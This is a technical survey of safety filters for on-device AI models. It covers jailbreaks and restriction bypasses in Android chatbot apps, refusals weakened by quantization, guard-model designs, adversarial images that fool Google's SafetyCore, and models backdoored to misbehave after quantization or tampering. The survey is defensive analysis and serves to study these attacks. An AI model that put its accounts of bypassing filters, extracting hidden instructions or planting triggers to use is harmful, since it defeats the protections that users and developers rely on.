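D4 is undetermined for every feature because the documents didn't show whether each one gives people the notice it should. For Apple's framework, they left unclear what notice accompanies a tool call. A company could resolve this by publishing what triggers a notice, who sees it, where the data goes and what kind of data it is. An auditor would also need records from a running device to confirm that the notices appear.

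The same gap matters for safety because a tool can bring unchecked text into the conversation or carry an answer out of it. A filter designer therefore needs to know exactly when tools run. Chung and Badhe also insist that a good score for a component is weak evidence about the whole product. If an app gives Apple's model a tool for sending mail, an audit of that app has to cover the mail's recipients and contents, as well as what the app stores. Similarly, AICore's filter can check the text of an answer but can't control what the app later does with it.

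The scores need some caution. Chung and Badhe both work at Google, and they assessed its product alongside its competitors'. To test the method, one of them and a Google colleague scored the four features separately and agreed on 19 of 20 items. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds because every feature had the same score on three of the five dimensions. They disagreed about AICore's accountability, which the author scored at level 1 and the colleague called undetermined. The final version uses the stricter answer. The Foundation Models scores also cover only the 2025 on-device interface, because Chung and Badhe chose to exclude the other models that Apple added to the framework in 2026.

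On this scale, Apple's and Google's descriptions of their safety filters could support level 2 at most, since a description is not a test.

### Checks in the app's own code

Ibrahim and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens when developers build restrictions themselves. They collected 181 Android apps by searching Google's app store for terms such as "chatbot", adding popular apps from news reports, and training a classifier to identify likely apps from their descriptions. The classifier found 3,859 candidates, of which they reviewed only those with over a million downloads, so the sample includes many widely used apps.

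Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the restrictions in these apps by purpose and by where the developer had put them.

| Purpose | Restriction on the model | Restriction in the app or its servers |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the amount of use | Hidden instruction or setting that limits answer length | Payment, a maximum input length, or shortened answers |
| Keep to a topic | Hidden instruction | Fixed choices, structured input, or no user input at all |
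| Prevent harmful content | Hidden instruction, or the model's own safety features | A separate moderation model |
| Protect confidential data | Hidden instruction | Access control |

The researchers could bypass a restriction in 127 apps, or 70% of the sample, though the restriction wasn't always a safety filter. Three quarters of the attacks could directly cost the developer money, typically because the developer pays for each request to the model. Some attacks exposed confidential instructions, including instructions to remove results about competitors.

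The researchers then built an automated tool, also called LM-Scout, and ran it on 2,950 apps. It gained unrestricted access to the model in 120 of them, or about 4%, without human help. This figure is best read as a minimum. It is much lower than 70% partly because the tool had to work unaided and remove all the restrictions, whereas the manual study counted an app if a skilled person could bypass just one.

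Ibrahim and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses to the difficulty of authenticating users to the server that runs the model. They also found no standard, secure framework for connecting Android apps to a model. Some apps contacted the model company's server directly, so their developers had no server of their own on which to repeat a check.

AICore supplies part of what was missing, at least for a local model, because it enforces the quota and the content filter outside the app. But a travel company that uses Gemini Nano still has to keep the conversation on travel through its own prompt or code, and anyone who alters the app can remove that limit. A developer who packages a different model inside an app has to provide the content filter as well. The study gives good reason to move checks out of the app, but it doesn't establish how well a system service would resist attack, because the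 researchers didn't attack AICore or Apple's framework.

### What relies on the built-in classifiers?

Phones also contain many small models that most users never notice. Other software uses their labels and scores, much as it uses a guard model's label. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) searched Apple's system software and two devices for models in CoreML, Apple's format for on-device machine learning, and catalogued 1,137 files. They counted 320 models on one test device running iOS 26.1, for jobs such as sorting text messages, managing battery charging and ranking suggested contacts. They write that other components treat the models' outputs as "ground truth".

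The clearest example is the text-message filter for US English. One model scores how likely a message is to be promotional. If the score is below 0.85, the message counts as transactional, a class that includes orders and reminders. The threshold is in a separate settings file, so the filter's behaviour depends on that file as well as on the model's weights. The same file has lists for fixed rules that could catch the model's mistakes, but they are empty. A second model then sorts transactional messages into groups such as finance and orders, but it doesn't recheck the first model's decision.

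Nothing in this sequence corrects a wrong label. Agyemang and colleagues wrote ten phishing messages, and Apple's message classifiers labelled eight or nine of them transactional, partly because the classifiers were built to recognise advertising, not phishing. The researchers measured only the labels and didn't check whether other software treated the messages differently in the inbox.

The researchers have less evidence that Apple's software in general trusts its models. They altered two models that feed suggestions to the user, and in one of them, changing 16 bytes reversed the answer for seven of eight test inputs. But they called the models directly and never observed an Apple feature acting on a false answer. The experiment does show that the altered models loaded and ran, and the researchers found no check on the individual files at that point.

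The researchers made these changes on a virtual iPhone from which they had removed Apple's restrictions, and they needed control over how the device starts up. An ordinary iPhone keeps its system files on a sealed, read-only volume and verifies the seal when it starts. Even an attacker with full administrative control of a running iPhone couldn't alter the models on that volume, and restarting the test device restored the originals. Apple delivers some other models separately and stores them outside the sealed volume. The researchers didn't try to alter those, and Apple hasn't specified in its talks how it delivers its guardrail models.

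Agyemang and colleagues suggest comparing each model file with a known fingerprint whenever it loads, which would have caught every change they made. This check would take little computation, and would help if someone could change a model file but not the code that checks it. An attacker who controls the operating system might be able to remove the check too.

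## How well do filters small enough for a phone work?

Even on a phone that nobody has tampered with, a filter has to share memory, processing power and battery with the model it checks. Memory is usually the tightest limit. *Could Mobile AI be Exploited?* tested only 4-bit models on phones because the 8-bit and 16-bit versions needed more memory than a phone allows one app, even though the models had only about 3 billion parameters. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a guard model with a billion parameters adds 30% to 100% to the main model's memory use. Developers therefore shrink both the model and the filter, which can make either less reliable.

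### How quantization affects refusals

Quantizing a model to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. The rounding errors slightly change the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). This matters for refusals because the first few tokens largely determine whether a reply refuses or complies. Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter, and the original model gives "I can't" a probability of 52% and "Sure" 48%. If the app always picks the more likely opening, the model refuses. If rounding moves three percentage points from "I can't" to "Sure", the model writes the letter. On another prompt, rounding might turn compliance into a refusal.

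*Could Mobile AI be Exploited?* compared server and phone versions of three models, all now old. Out of 939 questions, the number that got harmful answers rose from 60 on the server to 88 on the phone for Gemma-2B, from 230 to 302 for Phi-2, and from 10 to 268 for RedPajama-3B. Rounding may not explain the whole increase, because the two versions ran in different software, and a difference in how the two programs format a prompt could also change the answers.

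Quality tests don't reliably reveal when quantization has weakened a model's refusals. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 quantized builds of six models with less compressed versions. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality improved or fell by at most about two points. The largest drop in refusals was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score rose by 8 points. Seven of the ten builds used AWQ or GPTQ, which choose the rounded values using sample data. By contrast, no build in Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points, according to an AI judge. Kadadekar had no human labels to check the judge against.

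In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared 4-bit versions of three models with the originals to find out whether rounding errors have a different effect from any other disturbance of the same size. When a reply had already begun to comply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original. Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction, complying with 34.8% of prompts designed to get round its refusals, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

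Kaya then gave the two affected models artificial errors as large as the real ones but in random patterns. These random errors hardly changed the refusal rate on average. Doubling the real errors strengthened each effect, and reversing their sign appeared to reverse it. Whether refusals rise or fall therefore depends on the particular errors in each file, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Even half of Llama's real errors cut compliance by 5.8 points, while barely changing the model's score on a common quality measure.

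The 8-bit versions showed no significant change in these rates, although the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of individual prompts. A developer who tries a few prompts before and after quantization could easily mistake these changes for a real effect. Kaya's study is small, and the size of the effect is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya's own labels showed an increase of 19 points (95% interval 6 to 33), while the AI judge's labels showed an increase of 6.

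*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found a smaller average effect in eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A program that looks for typical refusal phrases recorded 4.7 points fewer refusals when the models were quantized to 4 bits. After correction against human labels, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points. The figures differ partly because the program makes mistakes and because a small model can fail to refuse without giving any real help. The effect also varied widely between models, and one model's recorded refusals fell by 18.5 points.

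A developer can't predict from the number of bits or a quality score whether a quantized model will still refuse what the original refused. The only dependable method is to run the same safety tests on the original and on the exact file that users will receive. An 8-bit version is the safer choice where it fits. Quantization changes a model's refusals by accident, but someone can also alter a model deliberately and pass it off as genuine.

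### Four ways to add a check

A separate check small enough to run beside the model can make up for weak refusals. *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model that Meta compressed for phones. *LiteLMGuard* uses a far smaller classifier that reads only the prompt. Alfarra and colleagues at the chip designer Qualcomm train the main model to imitate a guard model. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) coordinates several existing checks around a small model.

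| Design | Added to the main model | Speed | Result on harmful cases | Harmless cases blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | Guard model of 440 MB | At most 2.5 seconds to its first token, on a phone | F1 score of 0.904 on Meta's internal English test | 8.4% on the same test |
| *LiteLMGuard* | Classifier with 15 million parameters | About 135 milliseconds, on three phones | About 94% of prompts blocked, on two sets totalling 170 prompts | 1.6% or 2.9% on its own dataset. The other two sets have no harmless prompts |
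| Soft prompts, from Alfarra and colleagues | 100 learned vectors, under 1% extra memory | Under 10% more computation per token. No times published | Safe answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama rose from 95.75% to 98.5% on HarmBench | 36.1% of 2,000 safe prompts, against 27.3% without the method |
| SAFESHIELD | Rules, a prompt classifier, document search and output checks. Total size not published | 297 milliseconds on average for harmful prompts, but not on a phone | 88.0% of 200 prompts blocked | 10.5% of 200 prompts |

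These results come from different tests, so they can't show which design is best. The same model can score very differently on two tests. On a phone, Phi-2 gave harmful answers to 32% of the 939 questions described above, but to more than 80% of the harmful instructions in the tests of *LiteLMGuard*, which comes from the same research group. Scores also depend on which guard model judges the answers. Alfarra and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful prompts. One guard model classified 71% of its answers as safe, and another classified 92% as safe.

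Meta's guard model is now mainly of historical interest, but its development shows how a filter can be made smaller. Meta started with Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model that takes up about 2.8 GB in the phone software it used. It removed four of the sixteen layers, narrowed the rest, and quantized the weights, rounding them to 4 bits. It continued training with most of the weights rounded so that the model could adapt. A general model can produce about 128,000 tokens, but a guard model needs only 20, enough for "safe", "unsafe" and the numbers of the policy categories, so Meta removed the connections for the rest. It also trained the small model to match the outputs of a larger Llama Guard.

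At the speed Meta reported, checking both input and output with this model could add up to five seconds to a reply, although Meta tested on the phone's main processor rather than its AI accelerator.

*LiteLMGuard* is much faster because its classifier is tiny and runs once, before the main model starts. It works with any main model. But it doesn't check the answer, so it can't catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking prompt.

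Soft prompts avoid using a second model. They are learned vectors, in the same form that the model uses for words, which the app places before the user's request. The main model's weights don't change. During training, the model writes an ordinary answer to each prompt, and Llama Guard 3-1B estimates the probability *s* that the answer is safe. Training adjusts the vectors until the model alone behaves roughly like a guarded system that shows that answer with probability *s* and a fixed refusal with probability 1 − *s*. If the guard gave every draft of a threatening letter a 90% chance of being unsafe, the trained model should refuse about 90% of the time.

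Alfarra and colleagues use the total variation distance *D* to measure how closely the model imitates the guarded system. *D* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same set of responses. They prove that the average of any score between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2*D* between the two. If *D* is 0.05, for example, an average safety score on that scale can differ by at most 0.1. This guarantee covers only the imitation, and a perfect imitation would also copy the guard's mistakes.

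None of the four studies measured battery drain, but Alfarra and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, which is the nearest substitute. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, each token takes 6.24 billion operations without a guard. Soft prompts raise that by 9%, to 6.80 billion, and a guard model raises it by 39%, to 8.68 billion. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the guard model more than doubles the number of operations. Soft prompts also let the app show an answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a guard to read the whole text. But they produce only a trained refusal, with no label for the app's code to enforce.

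SAFESHIELD divides the work into four decisions: whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether stored documents support an answer, and whether to release the answer. It introduces no new detector. Each decision can affect the later ones. A rejected request never reaches the main model, so the average time for harmful prompts is short. When Zhou and colleagues removed the input check, that average rose from 297 milliseconds to about 4 seconds. The output stage would require a lot of computation for a phone, because one of its checks generates several versions of an answer and compares them to find unreliable claims.

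### How much do they catch?

*LiteLMGuard* correctly labelled 97.75% of the prompts in its own dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the dataset's 2,440 prompts, half as questions it could answer and half as questions it could not. This test was relatively easy because the classifier had learned from the same dataset. On two outside sets of harmful prompts, it blocked about 94%. Adding the filter to models reduced their unsafe answers by over 87% on average.

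The last two figures can both be right. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts and would answer 40 of them without a filter. The filter blocks 94 and lets 6 through, and the model answers 5 of those. Unsafe answers fall from 40 to 5, a reduction of 87.5%. The reduction is smaller than the blocking rate because it doesn't count blocked prompts that the model would have refused anyway.

Meta reported an F1 score of 0.904 and a false-alarm rate of 8.4% for its compressed guard model, but no detection rate. F1 combines the share of harmful cases that a classifier catches (recall) with the share of its flags that are correct (precision). If half the test cases were harmful, these figures would mean that the model caught about 89% of the harmful ones. Meta's test also shows little loss from compression in English, since the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.899.

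Results from outside Meta are less encouraging. Abbas and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 1B's labels with those of two human annotators on 90 responses from small models. The guard caught 57% of the responses that the annotators labeled harmful or partly harmful, and only about half of its flags were correct. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the 57% figure runs from 39% to 73%, and the annotators often disagreed before settling on final labels. Still, the study suggests that a guard model may do worse on another model's answers than it did on its maker's test.

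The main judge for soft prompts was Llama Guard 3-8B, a larger relative of the guard model used in training, so the two may make the same mistakes. When Alfarra and colleagues used an unrelated judge, soft prompts raised HarmBench scores by 6 points for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and by under 3 points for the larger one, although both models already scored above 92%. On a known set of prompts designed to defeat refusals, Llama Guard 3-8B rated 77% of the larger model's answers safe, up from 37%, which left nearly a quarter unsafe.

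When Zhou and colleagues tested their main model, Qwen3-4B, without SAFESHIELD, it refused 69.0% of the 200 harmful prompts, so the checks added 19 percentage points. On HarmBench, the checks cut the share of successful harmful requests from 15.75% to 0.25%. Almost all of that benefit came from the input check, and removing the output check made no difference. But on 120 harder cases meant to test the safety of answers, SAFESHIELD handled only 70% correctly.

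One of their experiments measured the effect of enforcing the input check's decisions. They let the check make and record decisions as usual, but allowed rejected requests to continue. The system then stopped 54.0% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%, although the detector was just as accurate. The remaining output checks and the model's own refusals stopped those requests.

### How often do they block harmless requests?

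A false-alarm rate that looks low can still mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose a phone's users make 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. At Meta's rate of 8.4%, the compressed guard model would block about 83 of the 990 harmless requests. Even if it caught 9 of the harmful ones, about nine blocks in ten would be wrong. On the same English test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard had a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. The gap was wider in some other languages, including German, where the rates were 13.5% for the compressed model and 3.2% for the large one.

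*LiteLMGuard* has the lowest published rate of the four, but only on its own dataset. The paper gives error rates of 1.6% and 2.9% for the two classes of prompt but doesn't specify which rate belongs to which class. The outside tests contained only harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100% on them.

Alfarra and colleagues also trained a version of their soft prompts with a different measure of distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence. It got similar safety scores but refused 84.6% of safe prompts, which would make an assistant nearly useless. Their preferred version refused 36.1% of safe prompts, almost the same as a full guard model. Most of those refusals came from the underlying model, which refused 27.3% of them with no added protection.

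SAFESHIELD blocked 10.5% of harmless prompts, while the main model alone refused 1.5%. A developer has to decide whether stopping 19 more harmful requests in every 100 is worth blocking 9 more harmless ones in every 100. That depends partly on how common harmful requests are, and they may be rare in ordinary use. False alarms may also lead people who wanted the filter to turn it off.

### What if someone keeps trying?

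Detection rates usually describe a single attempt, but a person whose request is blocked can rephrase it. If each attempt had an independent 87% chance of being blocked, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes would be about 50% (1 − 0.87⁵). With ten attempts, it would be 75%. With a blocking rate of 94%, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes would be 27%.

The 50% in the example assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are related. Repeating a request word for word doesn't help the user, because a fixed classifier gives it the same label each time. Rephrased requests also have a lot in common. In an extreme case, the filter might always catch requests about 87% of harmful subjects, however they are worded, and always miss the other 13%. Five attempts at one subject would then get past the filter only 13% of the time. But a person can also learn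 from each block which wording to avoid, and so succeed more than 50% of the time. Even when a request passes the filter, the main model may still refuse it.

A server can deter repeated attempts to get past a filter by counting an account's blocked requests, slowing the account down and eventually suspending it. Staff who notice a pattern can also correct the filter for everyone. When a phone is offline, the provider can't see failed attempts or suspend anyone. The phone's own software can still limit use, as AICore does with its quota for each app, but this only delays a persistent owner, who could still make 150 attempts in a month under a limit of five a day.

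## How do the checks fail when part of the device is compromised?

An attacker can defeat a filter by changing just one component between the stored model and the screen, without controlling the whole phone. Some attackers never touch the target phone, because they can study the same filter on their own phone.

The table follows the chain roughly in order. Most of the evidence comes from image models or from software on computers, and few tests examine a language model's filter on a phone.

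| Failure | Access the attacker needs | What is lost | Closest evidence | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model altered before installation | Ability to publish a model that others download | The match between the model people expect and the one that runs | Altered models built by researchers. Spread unknown | Verify the source, and test the exact file that users receive |
| Model file altered on the phone | Control of the app, or of the operating system for a built-in model | Integrity of the stored weights | Models from real Android apps | Check the file each time it loads |
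| Weights altered in memory | Control of the kernel, or a hardware fault | Integrity of the weights after loading | Simulation | Isolate the memory |
| Input altered before the check | Control of the app | The match between what arrived and what the filter examines | Real Android apps | Prepare the input outside the app |
| Input designed to fool the classifier | A copy of the classifier or a similar one | A correct verdict | SafetyCore, for false alarms only | Retrain and update the classifier |
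| Check never called | None if the app omits the check | Coverage | Documents, with no failure rate | Put the check where every route must pass |
| Verdict ignored | Control of the app, or none if users may override the verdict | Enforcement | Studies of apps, mostly with remote models | Enforce the verdict outside the app |
| Text changed after the output check | Control of the app, or sometimes only of text that the model reads | The match between checked and displayed text | A test of Apple's guardrails | Check the text in its final form |

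### SafetyCore

Google introduced SafetyCore in November 2024 as an Android service that classifies pictures for other apps. Google Messages uses it to detect nudity. The app blurs a suspect picture and shows a warning. It also warns people who are about to send or forward one.

The classifier runs on the phone for privacy. If it ran on a server, people would have to let Google examine their intimate pictures in order to be warned about them. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* states that classification happens only on the device and that Google receives neither the pictures nor the results.

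The drawback of this privacy is that every phone needs a copy of the model. For *Breaking SafetyCore*, three researchers at Skyld AI examined the copy on a Pixel 6 running Android 15. The model file was not encrypted, and they worked out what kind of picture it accepts and roughly what its four output scores mean. Encryption would have made this harder but not impossible, since the phone has to decrypt a model to run it. Quantization doesn't hide a model either, because the rounded weights closely approximate the originals.

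An attacker who has a copy of the model can privately test a thousand versions of a picture and send only the one that works.

The researchers slightly altered three harmless pictures and sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred all three. They conclude that explicit pictures could equally be altered to appear without a blur, but for ethical reasons they didn't show this. Their conclusion is plausible, since anyone who has the whole model can search for errors in either direction. But they also claim that an attacker could bypass the filter completely for any picture, and three false alarms can't establish that. They mention that ordinary image compression would remove part of the alteration, so the success rate in everyday messaging, which they didn't measure, might be lower.

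The researchers also tried to reconstruct the kind of pictures the model had learned from, but failed. This suggests that someone who can fool a model can't necessarily extract its training data, though one failed attempt doesn't prove that the data is safe.

According to the study, all Android phones share the same model, so an attack takes less effort to repeat. If an attacker spends ten hours finding a way to fool the classifier and then sends pictures to 1,000 people, that work comes to 36 seconds per recipient.

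None of those recipients' phones has to be compromised. Huang and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that an attacker can control what a victim's model receives, because people usually take their own photos and type their own prompts. That is reasonable for an app that identifies skin conditions from the owner's camera, but not for a message filter, which examines what other people send. Levy and Robinson are probably right that a child who is being groomed won't tamper with a filter, but the adult messaging the child may well try to get around it.

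Keeping the model secret would help only partly. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps by exploiting their models' similarity to public ones. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list another that succeeded 66.6% of the time across ten apps without access to the models' weights. Secrecy still has some value because attacks that use the model itself generally work better. A filter with public weights can still enforce its verdicts reliably, but more of them may be wrong when someone is trying to fool it.

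Google can make the classifier harder to fool by training it on altered pictures, though this tends to make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Correcting its answer for one altered picture helps little, because an attacker can easily generate another. Releasing a new version of the model may help more, since pictures altered to fool the old version might not fool the new one.

### How far does this apply to language models?

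The study is good evidence that people can copy a model stored on a phone and practise attacks on it. The same applies to a language model's filter, which also has to be on the phone if it is to work offline. If every phone has the same filter, an attack that works on one can be used against all of them.

The study is weaker evidence about how easily someone could fool a text filter. An attacker can brighten a pixel too slightly for anyone to notice, but replacing a word is a larger change and often alters the meaning. The researchers acknowledge that this makes text harder to attack. They add that many language models convert words to continuous numbers internally, so an attacker can search for a useful change in those numbers and then look for words that produce it.

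Text attackers have an easier task in one respect. Someone sending an altered picture wants it to look normal, but a device owner who wants help with a threatening letter doesn't care if the request looks strange, as long as the answer is useful.

The consequences of a mistake differ too. If SafetyCore misses a nude picture, the recipient sees it, but if an input check misses a harmful request, the model may still refuse or an output check may catch the answer. A language model also reads earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps other people's emails, which gives an attacker more places to put text. An image classifier's failure rate therefore can't be converted into a failure rate for a language model and its checks.

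### A model altered before anyone installs it

Many developers download an open-weight model and quantize it for phones. *LiteLMGuard* describes a threat to this practice that it calls an Open Knowledge Attack, in which someone alters a public model and republishes it. The alteration has no visible effect until the model is quantized, when its refusals weaken. The person who installs it may not know that anything is wrong.

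This requires no access to the victim's phone. The phone's own security can be intact, because the phone is running exactly the file its owner chose to install, but that file does not behave like the model it appears to be.

An attacker can alter a model so that it behaves normally at full precision and harmfully after quantization. *LiteLMGuard* cites work from 2024 in which Egashira and colleagues did this to models including Phi-2 and Gemma. Huang and colleagues describe a similar attack on image models, in which standard 8-bit conversion activates behaviour that is undetectable in the original. A developer who tests only the full-precision version would therefore approve the altered model. Quantization can also weaken refusals by accident, so a poor result after conversion doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the file.

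How often this happens is unknown. *LiteLMGuard* calls the severity "very high" and cites 346.3 million users of AI tools and 4.88 billion smartphone users. Those figures put an upper limit on how many people could be affected, but don't show how many have installed such a model. The paper also assumes, without presenting evidence, that users will notice the missing refusals, make increasingly harmful requests, and gradually become malicious. People who already want harmful answers can openly download a model without refusals, so the more likely victims are people who were counting on refusals, such as a parent who sets up a homework assistant.

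As a fix, *LiteLMGuard* proposes a separate input check, which blocked about 94% of harmful prompts in its tests. Changing the main model's weights doesn't change this filter. But the paper's main tests used seven ordinary published models, so they show how well the filter compensates for weak refusals, not how well it works after deliberate sabotage. An altered model might also give a harmful answer to a harmless-looking prompt, which no input check would catch. And if the model and its filter come in the same download, whoever altered one could have altered the other.

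A digital signature on the file can establish only who published it and that nobody has changed it since. If the publisher is the attacker, the signature will still be valid. A developer therefore needs to know that the file came from the model's original maker, and to run safety tests on the quantized version.

### Changes made on the phone

An Android app often contains its own model, so someone who can alter the app can also alter the model. In the DeepPayload experiment, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues include in their review, researchers found they could do this to 54 of 116 apps. They added a hidden trigger, so the model behaved normally until a particular pattern appeared. The altered models detected this pattern 93.5% of the time. An accuracy test without the pattern would be unlikely to reveal the change.

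A phone's owner can weaken a filter by installing an altered app, but an attacker has to persuade the owner to install it or gain control of the phone some other way. Models that come with the operating system are better protected. Agyemang and colleagues ran their altered models only after removing Apple's restrictions from a virtual iPhone.

The usual fix is to compare the model with a known fingerprint before using it. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a tool that adds this check to Android apps and ties each model to its app. If someone has changed the model, the app won't run it. MMGuard worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to model start-up. But the check is part of the app, so someone who can change the app may be able to remove it.

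A filter can also fail when its model is intact. Before an image classifier runs, the app resizes the picture and adjusts its colours, and a change to the code that does this can make the classifier examine something different from what the user sees. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that an attack of this kind succeeded in 81.56% of 320 Android apps. A chat app could fail in a comparable way if its code gave the guard model a shortened prompt and the main model the full one. Fingerprint checks on both models would still pass, because neither model would have been altered. No one appears to have measured this failure in language-model apps on phones.

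Checking the file when it loads also can't detect a change made to the weights in memory afterwards. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) found that changing under 0.2% of an older Llama model's weights could seriously weaken its refusals without much effect on its general ability. This was a simulation, with no phone or hardware attack involved, but someone who controls the kernel could in principle make such a change on a phone. Keeping the weights in memory that the kernel can't write to would prevent this, but it requires hardware support.

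### A check that the app never calls

SafetyCore runs only when an app calls it to classify something. It doesn't monitor the screen or scan the phone's photos. This limits what it can reveal about the phone's owner, but it also means that SafetyCore doesn't check pictures sent through apps that don't use it, even if nobody has attacked the phone.

Even in Google Messages, the check depends on settings. Google turns the warnings on by default for teenagers and for children whose accounts a parent supervises, and leaves them off for adults. A supervised child can't turn them off, but an unsupervised teenager can. The user must also be signed in to a Google Account in the app. Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes* adds that the phone's owner can uninstall SafetyCore, although a later update might restore it. Google's help pages don't explain what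 Messages does if SafetyCore is missing. If the owner wants the filter, a clear notice that the classifier is missing might be enough. But a filter meant to restrain the owner would have to block pictures whenever the classifier is missing, because otherwise uninstalling it would be the easiest way around the filter.

The filter stops *c* × *r* × *e* of all explicit pictures, where *c* is the share that arrive through apps that call the filter, *r* is the share of those that it flags, and *e* is the share of flags that lead to a block. For example, if *c* = 0.4, *r* = 0.9 and *e* = 1, it stops 36%. A classifier that missed nothing would raise this only to 40%, while doubling coverage (*c*) would raise it to 72%. Google hasn't published values for *c*, *r* or *e*.

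Google seems to be working on bringing its nudity check to more apps. Android Authority's *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (2026) found unfinished code that would connect SafetyCore to Android's photo picker, the screen where people choose pictures to share. Many apps use the picker, so they could get the check without building their own. The feature may never be released, and Android Authority points out that people could avoid it by sending a picture as a file. The UK's plan for nudity filters that cover the whole device would also have to deal with pictures sent as files.

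A check can also run too late in software that acts on a language model's answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied AI agents that run on people's own computers and can use their files, browser and messages. One example they describe is an add-on whose setup code runs before the agent checks whether that code is allowed to run. The check may still reach the right answer, so a log that records only the verdict would make it look successful even though the code had already run.

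### A verdict that nobody enforces

SafetyCore is designed to let people view or send a picture even after it detects nudity. Even a child with a supervised account can do this, according to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*. This is useful because the classifier makes mistakes, as Google admits, and an adult can reveal a holiday photo that was wrongly blurred. But the warning can then only help someone who doesn't want to see such pictures, or who might reconsider before sending one. It won't stop anyone who is determined to view or send them.

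A government that requires a block would need a different design. The classifier's errors would then be more serious, because the owner could no longer correct them with a tap.

A verdict that is supposed to be binding can also fail if someone alters the app that receives it. The best evidence for this is still Ibrahim and colleagues' study of Android apps, though most of those apps used remote models. *Breaking SafetyCore* didn't test this kind of failure, because its attack fooled the classifier without altering Google Messages. For a model on the phone, the fix is to enforce the verdict outside the app, as AICore does.

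Ordinary programming errors can have the same effect. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model refuses a dangerous request, but the program that interprets its reply discards the refusal. The model behaved correctly, and every other component might too when tested separately. In the agents they studied, all the components run with the same access to the computer, so nothing contains the damage if one of them fails.

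Researchers collected 446 publicly reported flaws in the code of one AI agent, OpenClaw. The flaws included programs that read files they shouldn't have and passwords that leaked into logs, so not all were failures of safety checks. But they show how many mistakes can accumulate in the code around a model, even when nobody has tampered with the model. No comparable count seems to exist for assistants on phones.

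Automated tools can find some of these mistakes before release. On 217 flaws that Zhang and colleagues had set aside for testing, the built-in rules of two code scanners found 21.7% and 13.8%. Rules written specially for AI agents raised these rates to 66.8% and 75.1%, but they produced so many false alarms on current code that people would have to review the results. A developer could also run a simpler test by making the filter return "unsafe" every time and confirming that nothing reaches the screen.

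### Text that changes after the check

An output check protects the user only if the app shows the same text that passed. After the check, an app might translate the answer, insert details from the user's contacts, or convert formatting codes into the characters people see. Each step can change the meaning. An attacker who controls the app can also alter the answer or replace it entirely.

RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that a test attack on Apple's guardrails succeeded in 76 of 100 trials because the checked text could differ from the displayed text. It also reports that Apple hardened the system in version 26.4. An attacker may be able to exploit such a difference without controlling the phone, by supplying text that the model reads, for example in a document.

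An intact app can avoid unchecked changes by converting the answer to its final form before checking it. But an attacker who controls the app can still change the text after the check. The device could sign the text that passed so that a recipient could detect a later change, but a person looking at an altered screen would have no reason to verify a signature. To protect that person, the component that checks the text would also have to control the display, or at least pass the text directly to something that does.

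### Which links have researchers studied?

Researchers know far more about stealing models from phones than about bypassing filters on them. In their table of attacks, Huang and colleagues list ten works on stealing models, eight on manipulating a model's inputs, four on hidden triggers, and only one on rewriting a model's weights directly. Of the 26 defences they tabulate, they list only MMGuard as a defence against altered models.

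Tsiatsikas and colleagues found a similar pattern in a partly overlapping set of papers. They give a total of 71 papers in their introduction but break down 61: 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. They assigned 43 of the 44 defence papers to a type of attack.

| Type of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs designed to fool the model | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 4 | 27 |
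| Exposure of private data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering with the model or its inputs | 2 | 3 |
| Physical attacks, such as measuring power use | 2 | 3 |
| Draining the battery or slowing the phone | 1 | 0 |

The first and fourth rows matter most for a safety filter, and together they have three defence papers. The review covered only work on models running on devices, so the zero in the first row leaves out general defences such as training on altered examples. According to Huang and colleagues, three tools that disguise a model's structure also make altered inputs harder to design.

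Neither survey has a category for a check that the app never calls, a verdict that it ignores, or text that changes after the output check. Huang and colleagues include a model's outputs in their definition of integrity, but none of their five types of attack concerns what an app does with an output. This is partly because they exclude general weaknesses in mobile apps unless these directly affect the model, and discarding a verdict can look like an ordinary software bug. But for the person the filter was meant to protect, the result is the same as if someone had disabled the classifier.

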